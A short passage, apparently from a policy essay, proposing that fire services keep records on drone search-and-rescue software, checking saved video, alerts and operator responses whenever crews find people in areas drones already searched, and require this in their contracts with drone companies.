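A fire service could collect the missing evidence fairly easily. Whenever a crew finds someone in an area the drones have already searched, the service could save the video and check whether the person was visible, whether the software raised an alert and whether anybody opened it. It could do the same when an operator finds a late alert in time to act on it. Aviation authorities have little reason to ask for these records, so fire services would have to require them in their own procedures and in their contracts with drone companies.
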